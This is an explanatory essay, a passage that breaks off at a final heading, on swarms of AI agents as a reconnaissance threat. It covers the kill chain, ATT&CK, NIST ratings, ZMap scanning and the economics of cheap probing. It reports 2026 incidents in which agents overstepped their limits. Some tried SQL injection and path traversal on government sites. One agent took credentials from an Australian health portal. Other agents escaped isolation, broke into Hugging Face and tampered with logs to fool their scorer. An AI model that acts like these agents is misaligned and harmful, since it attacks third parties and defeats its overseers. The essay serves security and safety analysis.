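# Swarms of AI Agents as a Reconnaissance Threat to Organisations

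## Reconnaissance, targeted attack and the usual picture of the attacker

In computer security, reconnaissance is the gathering of information about a system, its contents or its weaknesses, however that information is later used. Attackers do it before they break in, but it is also done by security firms that sell the results to the system's owner, researchers who measure the internet, and AI programs that are only looking something up for somebody. Much of it involves no contact with the system, since anyone can read an organisation's job advertisements or buy the results of someone else's scan. Probing is the active part of reconnaissance, in which someone sends requests to a system to learn how it responds. MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used public catalogue of attackers' methods, similarly distinguishes scans that reach the victim's machines "via network traffic"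 from information-gathering that involves no direct contact.

An imaginary statistics office has a public website, a data interface that lets outside programs query 20,000 records, and a test server that a developer set up years ago and everyone has since forgotten. Someone who opens the website and reads the list of departments is doing reconnaissance in the broad sense, though nobody would mind. A program that requests records missing from the catalogue, to test whether the interface returns an error or an answer, is probing.

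The office can see which identity made a request, but not who is behind it. An identity is whatever the office treats as one client, such as an account, an access key or a network address. A person may have several identities or share one with other people. A group's coverage is the share of the records that its clients have seen between them. If they have seen 5,000 of the 20,000 records, coverage is 25 per cent, whether one client fetched all 5,000 or fifty clients fetched a different hundred each. If the office also runs a detector that flags suspicious clients, the detector's false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that it flags by mistake.

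An agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by repeatedly choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. The tool may be a search engine, a browser or a program the agent has just written. Software agents are older than today's language models, but the older ones relied on predefined rules and had a limited ability to recognise patterns (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026, *LLM agents security duality*). The paper dates the change to the years from 2020, when developers began to connect language models to tools and let them act over many steps.

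*The Great Escape* (Fetterman, 2026), an analysis for Cisco's threat-research group Talos, defines a swarm of agents by its "coordinated behavior toward a shared objective" and sets no minimum number. (The analysis followed a series of incidents in 2026 in which OpenAI's models, during training and testing, reached outside websites and databases without the company's authorisation.) By this definition, forty agents that divide the statistics office's records among themselves are a swarm, but a thousand agents that a thousand strangers happen to send there on the same morning are not. The office may find it hard to tell the two apart.

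Hostile reconnaissance and task-driven probing differ in intent. Hostile reconnaissance is done by or for someone who means to break in, steal or extort. In task-driven probing, an agent probes while pursuing an ordinary task, without anyone intending an attack.

Attacks can be targeted or opportunistic. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the organisation in advance and devotes effort to it specifically. For example, someone who wants next month's inflation figure before the markets have it may attack the statistics office because only that office can supply it. In an opportunistic attack, the attacker starts from a known weakness and goes after whichever systems have it. The same office might then be attacked because its test server runs an old version of some program, as do ten thousand other machines belonging to unrelated owners.

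Defenders cannot prepare for every attack, so every defence plan depends on an adversary model, a set of assumptions about who attacks, why, with what means and in what order. Three such models have shaped much of defensive practice.

### The kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the phrase "kill chain" from American military doctrine, where it covers the steps from finding a target to assessing the damage. All three worked at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. They divided an intrusion into seven phases:

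1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for instance by combing conference proceedings and mailing lists for email addresses.
2. Weaponisation: the attacker combines a remote-access program with code that exploits a flaw, often inside an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the package travels to the target, typically as an email attachment, through a website or on a USB stick.
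4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, because of a software flaw or because it has fooled a user.
5. Installation: the remote-access program settles on the machine, so that the attacker can return.
6. Command and control: the machine contacts a server that the attacker runs, which gives the attacker "hands on the keyboard" inside the network.
7. Actions on objectives: only now does the attacker do what the whole effort was for, usually copying data out.

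The argument depends on the phases forming a chain. An attacker has to get through every phase, so a defender who blocks any one of them stops the intrusion. Attackers also have to economise, so they reuse tools and servers across attempts, and defenders can learn to recognise them.

Hutchins and colleagues illustrate this with three emails from March 2009. The first went to five people at the company and appeared to be about an aerospace conference. Its attachment exploited a flaw for which no patch yet existed. A similar email followed a day later. The third, on 23 March, looked unrelated because it had a different sender, a subject line about celebrities, and an attachment that exploited a flaw unknown to both the software's maker and the defenders. But its sender had connected from the same network address as the sender of the second email, the program hidden inside was identical to the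 earlier ones, and the defenders stopped it.

Lockheed Martin's analysts inferred the reconnaissance only afterwards, because the first two emails contained exact copies of documents from a professional association's website, which the attacker must have obtained there. The model also offers few defences against reconnaissance. For each phase, the paper lists measures under six headings (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive, destroy), but for reconnaissance it fills in only two: website analytics to detect it and firewall rules to deny it.

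The attacker in this model is a person or team with money, training and patience. Hutchins and colleagues describe "advanced persistent threats", groups that run campaigns over several years to obtain economic, proprietary or national-security secrets. Such a group picks its victim, works largely by hand and comes back after a failure. The paper contrasts these groups with the older threat of viruses and worms, which spread by themselves. According to the paper, antivirus software had greatly reduced that threat. In this model, targeted attacks depend on human judgement, and automation is a feature of indiscriminate ones. Not all human attackers fit this description. Packt's *What is an Intrusion Kill Chain?*, a textbook treatment of the chain, concedes that many select their targets opportunistically, often by coincidence.

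### ATT&CK

MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK, describes attacks with a less fixed order and fewer requirements for the attacker. It sorts behaviour into tactics (the attacker's goals at a given moment) and techniques (ways of reaching those goals). The current version, which MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates to 13 October 2026, contains 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on ordinary organisational networks, and adds techniques that involve AI.

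Reconnaissance is one of the 15 tactics and has eleven techniques of its own. Four involve gathering information about the victim's machines, its network, its people's identities and the organisation itself. Five involve searching places where such information can be found, from social media and code repositories to commercial databases. Another involves sending staff deceptive messages to extract information. The remaining technique, Active Scanning, is the closest to probing and takes three forms. An attacker may sweep a block of network addresses, check whether a machine's software matches a known flaw, or guess the names of pages and files from a list of words. MITRE lists searching the victim's own website separately from Active Scanning, although the statistics office would receive both a search and a scan of its website as incoming requests.

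Reconnaissance in ATT&CK can also happen more than once. An attacker may use what they learn to break in, to decide what to go after once inside, or to guide further reconnaissance. ATT&CK does not require the attacker to be rich, skilled or persistent.

Reconnaissance, as MITRE defines it, requires an attacker with a purpose. MITRE describes a tactic as the "why" of a technique, and defines the Reconnaissance tactic as an adversary's attempt to gather information for planning future operations. Whether a page request counts as reconnaissance therefore depends on whether the sender has such a plan. This is easier to judge when reconstructing a known break-in than when reading the log on the day the request arrives.

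MITRE's *Active Scanning*, the entry on sweeps of address blocks, warns that preventive controls cannot easily stop such sweeps because the attacker acts outside the organisation's defences. It advises reducing the amount and sensitivity of the data that outsiders can reach.

### NIST's ratings

Neither the kill chain nor ATT&CK gives an organisation a way to decide how much to worry about a particular attacker. For that, many turn to risk assessment. NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for federal agencies and which anyone may use, treats risk as a function of how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be. An assessor begins by listing the possible sources of threat. Each adversary on the list then gets three ratings, on a five-step scale whose ends look roughly like this:

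| | Very low | Very high |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Very limited resources, expertise and opportunities | Very sophisticated expertise and ample resources, enough for continuous and coordinated attacks |
| Intent | Wants to disrupt or deface, with no concern about detection | Wants to cripple or destroy a core function from a position inside the systems |
| Targeting | May have no particular organisation in mind | Uses reconnaissance to pursue one organisation persistently, down to specific employees or suppliers |

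A foreign intelligence service that wanted the unpublished inflation figure would score high on capability and targeting, while a teenager with a downloaded scanner would score near the bottom of the table. The guide uses the phrase "targets of opportunity" at the second-lowest level of its targeting scale, for an adversary who uses public information to pursue a class of valuable organisations and targets whichever of them is available.

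NIST keeps the ratings separate and prescribes no formula for combining them, so an assessor can describe an adversary with high capability and very low targeting. An organisation may drop a type of attack from its assessment if it has identified no adversary capable of carrying it out. Underestimating capability can therefore remove whole classes of attack from the plan.

NIST's guide also uses the term "threat shifting" for how an attacker responds to a safeguard: the attacker may wait, move to a less well protected target, commit more resources or change method. The perceived benefit influences how far the attacker will go. The ratings therefore describe an attacker who weighs effort against reward and whom a defender can discourage.

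NIST's guide does cover harm without malice. Besides adversaries, it lists accidental, structural and environmental sources of threat, which assessors rate only by the range of their effects. "Accidental" means erroneous actions by individuals, such as users and administrators, in the course of their everyday responsibilities. Task-driven probing by an agent does not obviously fit that description.

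### Scanning before agents

Probing on a vast scale is considerably older than AI agents. *ZMap* (Durumeric, Wustrow and Halderman, 2013) presented a free scanner from the University of Michigan that could check the whole public IPv4 address space for one kind of service in about 44 minutes, using a single ordinary server that sent up to 1.4 million packets a second. IPv4 is the older and still very common system of internet addresses, with about 4.3 billion possible numbers, some of them reserved. A service such as a website listens on a numbered channel called a port. ZMap sends one small packet to the same port at every address, and any machine listening there sends back an acknowledgement. One packet per address was enough to find an estimated 98 per cent of the listening machines.

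Earlier surveys had been much slower. One in 2010, which collected the security certificates of encrypted websites, took three machines three months. Another in 2011 took 25 machines 25 hours. ZMap needs a second program to fetch the certificates, and together they did the same job on one machine in under ten hours. A year after the first ZMap paper, Adrian, Durumeric and colleagues cut the time for scanning one port, without fetching certificates, to four and a half minutes on a fast enough connection.

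Part of the speed comes from how little ZMap has to remember. It treats each address as a number $a_k$ and computes the next one by multiplication:

$$a_{k+1} = g \cdot a_k \bmod p, \qquad p = 2^{32} + 15$$

Here $p$ is a prime slightly larger than the number of addresses. If the multiplier $g$ is a primitive root of $p$, the sequence reaches every usable address exactly once before it repeats, so the scanner does not need a list of the addresses it has already visited. The order looks random, so no single network receives a burst of traffic. The replies from scanned machines do not affect which address comes next.

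This was already enough for opportunistic attack. In late January 2013 a researcher published flaws in software that many home network devices used. Durumeric and colleagues wrote a probe for this software in about four hours. On 11 February they ran the scan in under two hours and found 3.4 million devices still vulnerable. They noted that an attacker could have infected all of them in about the time the scan took. They also looked for the entry points that the anonymity network Tor deliberately leaves unlisted, and found between 79 and 86 per cent of them. Leaving a server unannounced does not hide it, so the statistics office should assume that scanners have found its test server many times.

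Such traffic is now routine. *Ten Years of ZMap* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the first quarter of 2024 the tool accounted for 35 per cent of all packets in internet-wide scans that used TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic. Most ZMap traffic came from security companies and cloud providers. The largest single source was Google's cloud, where the main user was a firm that sells its customers an inventory of their own exposed machines. Criminals also use ZMap. Some have scanned for vulnerable services from hosting companies that shelter abusive customers, and two families of malware that hijack household devices began using it between 2021 and 2023. Organisations were receiving probes of unclear purpose long before AI agents sent any. Durumeric and colleagues note that when a scan comes from a shared cloud provider, its intent is difficult to establish without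 seeing what the scanner does after the first contact.

A scan of this kind yields a list of addresses at which something answered, but devices in the middle of a network often answer for services that do not exist. ZMap finds only *potential* services, as its developers put it, and most of the work lies in the follow-up scans. Those scans are also automatic, and a vulnerability scanner will even compare a program's version with the versions known to be flawed, but it follows rules that someone wrote beforehand. In the 2013 survey, people knew which flaw they were looking for and spent four hours writing code that could find only that flaw.

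An agent reads a server's reply, interprets it and chooses what to try next. At the statistics office, a scanner records that a machine at a certain address accepts web connections, then moves on to an unrelated address on another continent. An agent that reaches the same machine reads the page that comes back. It may work out from the wording that this is an old copy of the data interface, compare it with the public version, and request something the public version does not offer. If the server refuses, the agent reads the refusal, which may suggest a different request. It can do this even with a server that nobody has seen before or written a rule for. The agent can also use a scanner as one of its tools and take over the work of the analyst who used to go through the results. Most addresses on such a list never got a second look, partly because analysts had limited time.

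## How a search for information turns into probing

Suppose someone asks an agent how many bakeries closed in a certain district in 2014, and the answer is in the imaginary statistics office's database. The agent requests the table of business closures, as any visitor might, but the data interface returns a message that it has no figures for that district. Many people would stop there or write to the office. The agent still has a goal and steps left in its budget, so it keeps trying. It requests figures for a neighbouring district to find out whether the year or the place is the problem, and looks for an old copy of the table elsewhere. The office files districts under code numbers that its catalogue does not explain, so the agent tries the numbers one after another. Then it sends a number that no district could have and reads the error message. If the message reveals which database program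 the office uses, the agent's next request may contain part of a database command, to test whether the program will run it.

The office's security team would rightly log that last request as an attack, although the agent is still trying to count bakeries. An impatient researcher will try code numbers in sequence when a database is badly documented, but this already counts as probing. The later steps follow the same loop of acting and reading the result. Unless its training or instructions set a boundary, the agent can go from looking things up to testing for weaknesses without changing its goal.

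Much of the public evidence for such sequences comes from Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies the behaviour of AI models. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) draws on the public records of a link-scanning service that agents had used to reach websites they could not open directly. The records contain the agents' requests, but not their instructions or reasoning.

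The earliest clear case dates from 6 March 2026, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. It asked for the data directly, then tried an indirect route, and when that also failed, tried a more elaborate one. From mid-April, the same approach appears in thousands of requests. Cable and colleagues also found bursts of simpler requests from November 2025, for theme-park figures and Thai government data, but they are less confident that the same agents sent those.

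### Rewarding only the answer

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a scorer grades each attempt, and training makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI describes using research questions on many subjects, like those users might ask, to make a model better at finding and interpreting public information.

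For such questions, checking the final answer is much easier than checking whether the agent behaved acceptably along the way. Suppose the scorer therefore gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including an honest report that the figure is unavailable. An agent that stops at a refusal gets 0. An agent that continues has an expected score of $p$, its probability of finding the answer. Since $p$ cannot be negative, continuing never has a lower expected score than stopping.

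A penalty changes the calculation. If the scorer notices an overstep with probability $d$ and deducts $c$ when it does, continuing pays whenever

$$p > d \cdot c$$

With a one-in-fifty chance of success and a scorer that detects one overstep in ten, the penalty must exceed a fifth of the full reward before stopping becomes the better choice. If the scorer never checks how the agent reached its result, $d = 0$ and no penalty is large enough.

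Training turns this arithmetic into habit. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each attempt changes the model's adjustable numbers $\theta$ according to

$$\Delta\theta \propto R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the model gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $R$ is the score for the whole attempt. The same $R$ multiplies every term. If an agent reads three ordinary pages, tests the site for a weakness and then finds the right figure, training strengthens all those steps alike, even if the test didn't contribute to the success. Practical methods usually subtract the average score from $R$, so that attempts scoring below average, including an honest attempt that ends at the refusal, become less likely.

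However, this reward would strengthen a lucky guess, or finding the figure in an old newspaper, as much as it would strengthen probing. It favours trying something else after a failure, and testing for weaknesses is one of the options left once the ordinary routes have failed.

In most of the incidents, outsiders can only infer how the scorer worked. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports requests that match a question in a public benchmark. Cable, Chiu and colleagues take this as a sign that someone was grading the agents on retrieving an obscure fact, and that the task didn't involve hacking.

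### Five attempts that apparently failed

Transluce's two reports of September 2026 describe five sites that agents tried to hack. The second report adds records from a Portuguese web archive to those from the link scanner.

| Site and date in 2026 | Data sought | Furthest step | Result | Link to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico digital library, 25–26 May | A restricted record | Attempts to insert database commands and to reach files outside the public area | No sign of success | No direct link |
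| Data USA, 28 May | Public data, for a routine lookup | A small number of test attacks | No sign of success | Direct link to a swarm that OpenAI has confirmed as its own |
| Library and Archives Canada, 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records from 1905 to 1911 | 13 requests carrying attack payloads | Apparent failure | No confident attribution |
| US Department of Education, 17 June | School counsellors and race-related bullying in four states | An attempt to insert a database command | Failure, with no effect on services | Suggestive tags in the requests |
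| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, 20–21 June | Aggregate health statistics | Attempts to bypass access controls | Failure, though agents obtained public figures by other routes | Direct link to the same swarm, and OpenAI's own confirmation |

At the first two sites and at the Australian institute, the hacking attempts came after agents had failed to get the data by normal means. Cable and colleagues describe the activity as minor in extent. They found no evidence that any attempt worked, but their records are incomplete, and they cannot rule out a success through another channel.

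The New Mexico and Education Department attempts both included SQL injection, in which the sender hides a database command in a search value and a badly written site passes it on to its database. Agents at New Mexico also tried path traversal, a request for files outside the folders that a site makes public. Security staff have known both kinds of attack for decades, and vulnerability scanners routinely test for them. Searchlight New Mexico's *AG, Santa Fe lawmaker pitch AI safety measures after UNM breach* (2026) describes the target there as a restricted record. If that is right, the agent had run into a limit that the library set on purpose, whereas the data at several of the other sites was public but awkward to extract.

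The Education Department case has the most detailed record. The question apparently came from DeepSearchQA, a Google benchmark of web-search tasks. It asks which of South Carolina, North Carolina, Georgia and Virginia had the highest ratio of full-time-equivalent school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. The department's site identifies years, measures and states by code numbers. Agents often found the right year by trying the codes in order, much as the agent looking for bakeries did.

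The answer requires eight figures, two for each of four states. On 17 June, agents sent the site more than 200,000 requests, an average of more than two a second. Each agent may have sent only a modest number. Training and benchmark testing both commonly set many copies of a model to work on the same question. Copies that do not share their findings must each work out the same code numbers, which multiplies the requests to the site.

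In the 40 seconds before the injection attempt, the site received a series of requests with strange values in place of a state's number, including a negative number and an empty field. Cable and colleagues consider the purpose of these requests unclear without the agents' reasoning. The agents could equally have been looking for a value that returns all the states or testing how carefully the site checks its input. The injection attempt is ambiguous in the same way. A command that defeats a filter on states also returns more states, so an agent may have treated it as another way to get the table.

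Of 899 recorded requests to Library and Archives Canada's collection search, 13 (1.4 per cent) carried attack payloads, meaning content built to exploit a flaw. The rest were ordinary, if aggressive, searches for divorces from more than a century ago.

News reports have sometimes identified who ran the agents with more confidence than the evidence supports. *UNM is first known public target of rogue OpenAI hacking attempt* (2026), from the Albuquerque public radio station KUNM, attributes the New Mexico attempt to OpenAI outright. Cable and colleagues make a direct link to OpenAI only for Data USA and the Australian institute, based on shared targets, tactics and timing. They do not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics and dates resemble those of activity they do attribute to the company.

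The Education Department case falls somewhere in between. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) applies the same caution to both governments' sites. *AI Agents Aimed SQL Injection at US and Canadian Government Sites* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the researchers linked some of the agents to OpenAI. The main clue is a tag beginning with "oai" in more than 10,000 of the requests, and 99.6 per cent of those requests fit the question about counsellors. Any sender could forge such a tag, but an agent working on a school-statistics task had little reason to.

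Agents' activity on many other American sites stopped short of hacking. Cable and colleagues list the White House, the Departments of War, Justice and Commerce, the public-health agency CDC, the financial regulator SEC, and agencies in five states. Agents often used these sites in ways their owners had not intended, and sometimes broke explicit usage policies. The researchers have not found an agent in this material obtaining information that was not already public.

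### Access to non-public data in Australia

The evidence that agents got further comes from the Australian government and OpenAI. Telecompaper's *Australia launches probe after OpenAI AI agent accessed govt portal* reports Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's announcement that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June. The portal publishes figures, such as spending, on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached public and non-public files, but Albanese said there was no evidence that it had accessed anyone's personal information.

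According to OpenAI's statement, which Gibson reproduces, the model was supposed to find how much the government spent per head on skin medicines in different parts of Victoria. It had trouble getting the figure and, while looking for it on the portal, discovered a way to gain non-public access. It then ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files and credentials along with aggregate statistics. It also read the service's technical information and source code. OpenAI maintains that the model did all this to get the original figure.

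The loop therefore continued after the agent gained access. An agent looking for a spending figure may search the same places as an intruder looking for something to steal, and the organisation has to deal with the consequences in either case. A thief who obtains credentials that an agent collected while looking for a statistic can use them like any others.

At two state bodies, agents reached information that was less clearly meant to be accessible. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, a model used a public mapping tool that supplies credentials to every visitor's browser. The model sent further requests through the tool and received configuration details, operational logs and information about the website. In Victoria, agents found an exposed access key to the health information agency's reporting system and used it to retrieve settings and aggregate survey results. According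 to OpenAI's statement, it is unclear how much of this information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's own policies.

These cases are hard to classify as either breaking in or looking things up. A key left in public view gives access without any exploit, and a public tool may return more than its owners meant to publish. A conventional scanner can also find an exposed key, but the agent has a task it can use the key for.

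The statement reports no access to individual medical, crime or survey records in any of the three cases. This finding rests on OpenAI's review of its own activity. The statement also confirms the failed attempts to bypass access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and describes the downloaded material as apparently public.

OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models accessed the sites in ways they "were not authorised to", and calls this "a new kind of cyber incident". Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) mentions a later notice from OpenAI about a sixth Australian government site. Asymmetric Security puts the number of websites involved in the wider activity at 55.

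Models from other developers have shown milder forms of the same behaviour. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a running list of cases, includes a volunteer's report of October 2026 on public benchmark runs in which MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5 tried to get past registration and bot checks, including at the EPA, the American environmental agency. The report does not establish that any of them succeeded. Three developers besides OpenAI, the Chinese companies behind MiniMax and GLM and the American one behind Grok, therefore have models that respond to an obstacle by looking for a way round it. Getting past a bot check is much less serious than running commands on a government server. However, Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic reviewed its own transcripts and found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems.

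### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most severe case began with a task that itself involved hacking, which stretches the idea of an ordinary task. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. The assignment covered only the practice program, and nobody had directed the agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

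*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. The three spent six days at OpenAI's premises and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Transluce did not have that reasoning for the web lookups.

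Many of the agents had been given a task with no legitimate solution. The benchmark's developers estimate that about 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs cannot be broken through the specified flaw. Agents with these impossible tasks began to look for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. OpenAI had meant to keep all the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

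On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. By the afternoon of 11 July agents were running code on the company's servers, and by early the next morning they had reached private database records and private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped at about half past one that night, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

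Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked. They hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs there that would show it. Stealing the answers mattered less, because agents had already found a shortcut that produced the correct proof for any task. But the task instructions had told them that approaches other than the intended one would fail, and they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a proof obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not built such a check, so the agents could have submitted the proof and received full marks.

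Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that most transcripts were far too long for them to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that made frequent mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 per cent of the participants in the attack. All or nearly all of the other participants ran on an internal research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but are not confident that they would have caught them. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the explanations of why particular agents acted as they did.

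### The dispute over the cause

Commentators disagree about what kind of failure this was. Some see misalignment, meaning that a model pursues a goal in ways its developers do not want. Others suspect that particular training runs taught the behaviour. Still others offer a less dramatic explanation, that OpenAI gave software a score to maximise and then failed to contain it.

thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, takes the misalignment view and considers the case "exactly what has been predicted", on more levels than he had expected. The strongest support for him comes from the transcripts. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and they joined it anyway. Among 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent took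 part. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. An agent that had simply misunderstood its instructions would have had no need to do that. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot.

The agents in those transcripts still had a narrow goal. In the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, whenever agents gave a reason for tampering with their records, it was to deceive the automatic scorer, never a person. Nothing in their account suggests that the agents cared about Hugging Face for its own sake. The transcripts also cover only this one incident. The agents' reasoning during the web lookups is not public, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the agent that tried to inject a command into the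 Education Department's database recognised that it was overstepping. The evidence of intent from the Hugging Face incident does not establish intent in a search for school counsellors.

The main evidence that agents learned this behaviour is its timing. In November 2025 agents may have used the link scanner just to look things up. By March 2026 they were finding ways round access limits, and by May and June they were trying to get past websites' defences. Cable and colleagues say this progression is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, but does not prove it. Other explanations would produce a similar record. OpenAI may have started using a more capable model in the spring, set harder questions, or run more agents, which would make rare behaviour show up more often. The November requests may also have come from different agents.

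Another difficulty with this explanation is that reinforcement learning strengthens what succeeds, and the five hacking attempts that Transluce found apparently failed. It is hard to see how attempts like these could have earned a reward. Milder steps could have, because agents did obtain public statistics by indirect routes at the Australian institute, and an agent graded only on its answer would have scored for that. Training may therefore have rewarded a general habit of trying another route after every refusal, and the hacking attempts may be occasional extreme cases of that habit. This would also help explain why models from other developers behave similarly, since a quirk of one OpenAI training run could not have affected them. Those developers may well use similar rewards, but the benchmark report does not establish that.

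The Australian cases lend considerable support to the containment account. The model in the Medicare incident was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products, yet it could reach live government websites. According to Gibson, the company's remedies include tighter network restrictions, wider monitoring and controls to block live internet access. If those controls work, similar training runs will stop troubling outside websites regardless of what the model would do with access, which may be all that matters to the websites' owners.

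Containment would not help with agents that must use the live internet on a customer's behalf. Weak containment also explains only how the requests got out, not why an agent composed an attack on a statistics portal. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

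The break-in at Hugging Face is hard to explain with the other half of the deflationary account, that the software did what it was rewarded for. The scorer offered no reward for the break-in and would have accepted the shortcut the agents already had. Some agents even took part in experiments that risked failing their own task, to gather information for the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score would have refused. Their participation can be partly explained by the fact that many of them had little budget left, or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so they had little to lose. A researcher also told the investigators that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. But these explanations rely on habits from earlier training that the agents carried into a setting where those habits brought no reward.

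A reward for the answer and an open connection are enough to explain everything in the public record about the web lookups, and claims about deeper aims go beyond that record. The Hugging Face case needs more explanation, because agents there persisted in conduct that they themselves had identified as out of bounds, and did so on a false belief about the scorer. If training produced that persistence, the behaviour was both learned and misaligned, so the two explanations are compatible. A developer who accepted this would have to change both where it lets agents connect and how it rewards them, for instance by giving credit for an accurate report that a figure is unavailable.

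Researchers could test the link to training directly by giving versions of one model, saved at different stages of training, the same unanswerable questions on a practice website and counting how often each version goes from searching to testing for weaknesses. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside investigators to examine whether such misbehaviour stems from specific reinforcement learning runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. The August investigation could not do this because its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI had also deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, so the investigators could not prompt it.

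## What probing costs and which organisations become worth probing

An attacker who wants to make money has to decide which organisations are worth examining, because examining them takes resources, which until recently meant mostly people's time. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) used this constraint to explain why only a small fraction of the close to two billion people online seemed to come to harm each year, even though many neglected basic precautions.

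Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, distinguished attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. The cost of a scalable attack hardly depends on how many people it reaches. As Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* explains, an attacker who already has the equipment can send ten million phishing emails for little more than the price of five million. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, such as reading up on a company's finance director before writing to her.

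The targeted attacker therefore reaches far fewer people and has to earn more from each. She can do so only if a few people hold most of the value and she can identify them from outside. Wealth is concentrated enough for this, and Herley notes that fewer than 2 per cent of Americans have more than the average wealth. But the attacker must ignore nearly everyone else, because attacking them would lower her average return.

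*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses similar reasoning to explain why people with bad passwords mostly go unharmed. Someone who attacks in bulk needs the attack to be profitable on average, which depends on the precautions of the whole population. Knowing the name of a customer's dog may open an occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the names are worth. Security advice, by contrast, is often based on the assumption that an attacker will find the weakest link, so any careless habit leads to disaster.

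### When a probe pays

Suppose that probing one target costs $c$, that the chance of a useful find is $p$, and that such a find is worth $v$ to the attacker. Probing pays on average when

$$p \times v > c$$

or, put differently, when $v$ exceeds $c/p$. To take purely illustrative figures, let one probe in a hundred turn up something useful. If a person does the work and it costs $500, the find has to be worth more than $50,000. If an agent does it for $2, anything over $200 will do.

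At the imaginary statistics office, next month's inflation figure is valuable enough to justify probing by either a person or an agent. Suppose the forgotten test server holds a list of survey contacts for which a fraudster would pay $1,000. The average return from probing it is then $10, which would never cover a person's time but is five times what the agent costs. Agents therefore make similar targets worth probing, such as small firms, schools, local councils, and neglected parts of large organisations.

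If the number of organisations holding something worth at least $v$ is proportional to $1/v$, a simple version of the concentrated distributions that Herley describes, then a threshold 250 times lower makes 250 times as many organisations worth probing. Most would yield little, though. A target worth $300, for example, returns $3 on average for every $2 spent.

When probing costs less, attackers also have less need to recognise a good target in advance. In the later article *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley calculates how hard it is to recognise one. Let $d$ be the share of potential targets that would yield a profit and $T$ the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. To choose well, the attacker needs outward signs that are at least $T/d$ times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and one attack in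 20 must succeed, the signs have to be 500 times as common. Very few signs meet that standard, and Herley points out that even mammograms, after decades of refinement, reach a ratio of only about 14.5.

An attacker who spends $500 per attempt and earns $10,000 from each success breaks even with one success in 20 attempts. At $2 per attempt, one success in 5,000 is enough. The attacker can then choose targets almost indiscriminately, so organisations that were safe because they looked unremarkable lose much of that protection.

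Even at $2 a visit, the cost of probing grows with the number of targets. Herley calls an attack scalable only if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost, whereas twice as many agent visits cost about twice as much. Collecting a million dogs' names at $2 each would cost $2 million. If one name in 10,000 opened an account with $1,000 in it, the attacker would get back $100,000. Florêncio and Herley's argument therefore still applies to people whose details are worth so little to an attacker.

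### What two dollars buys

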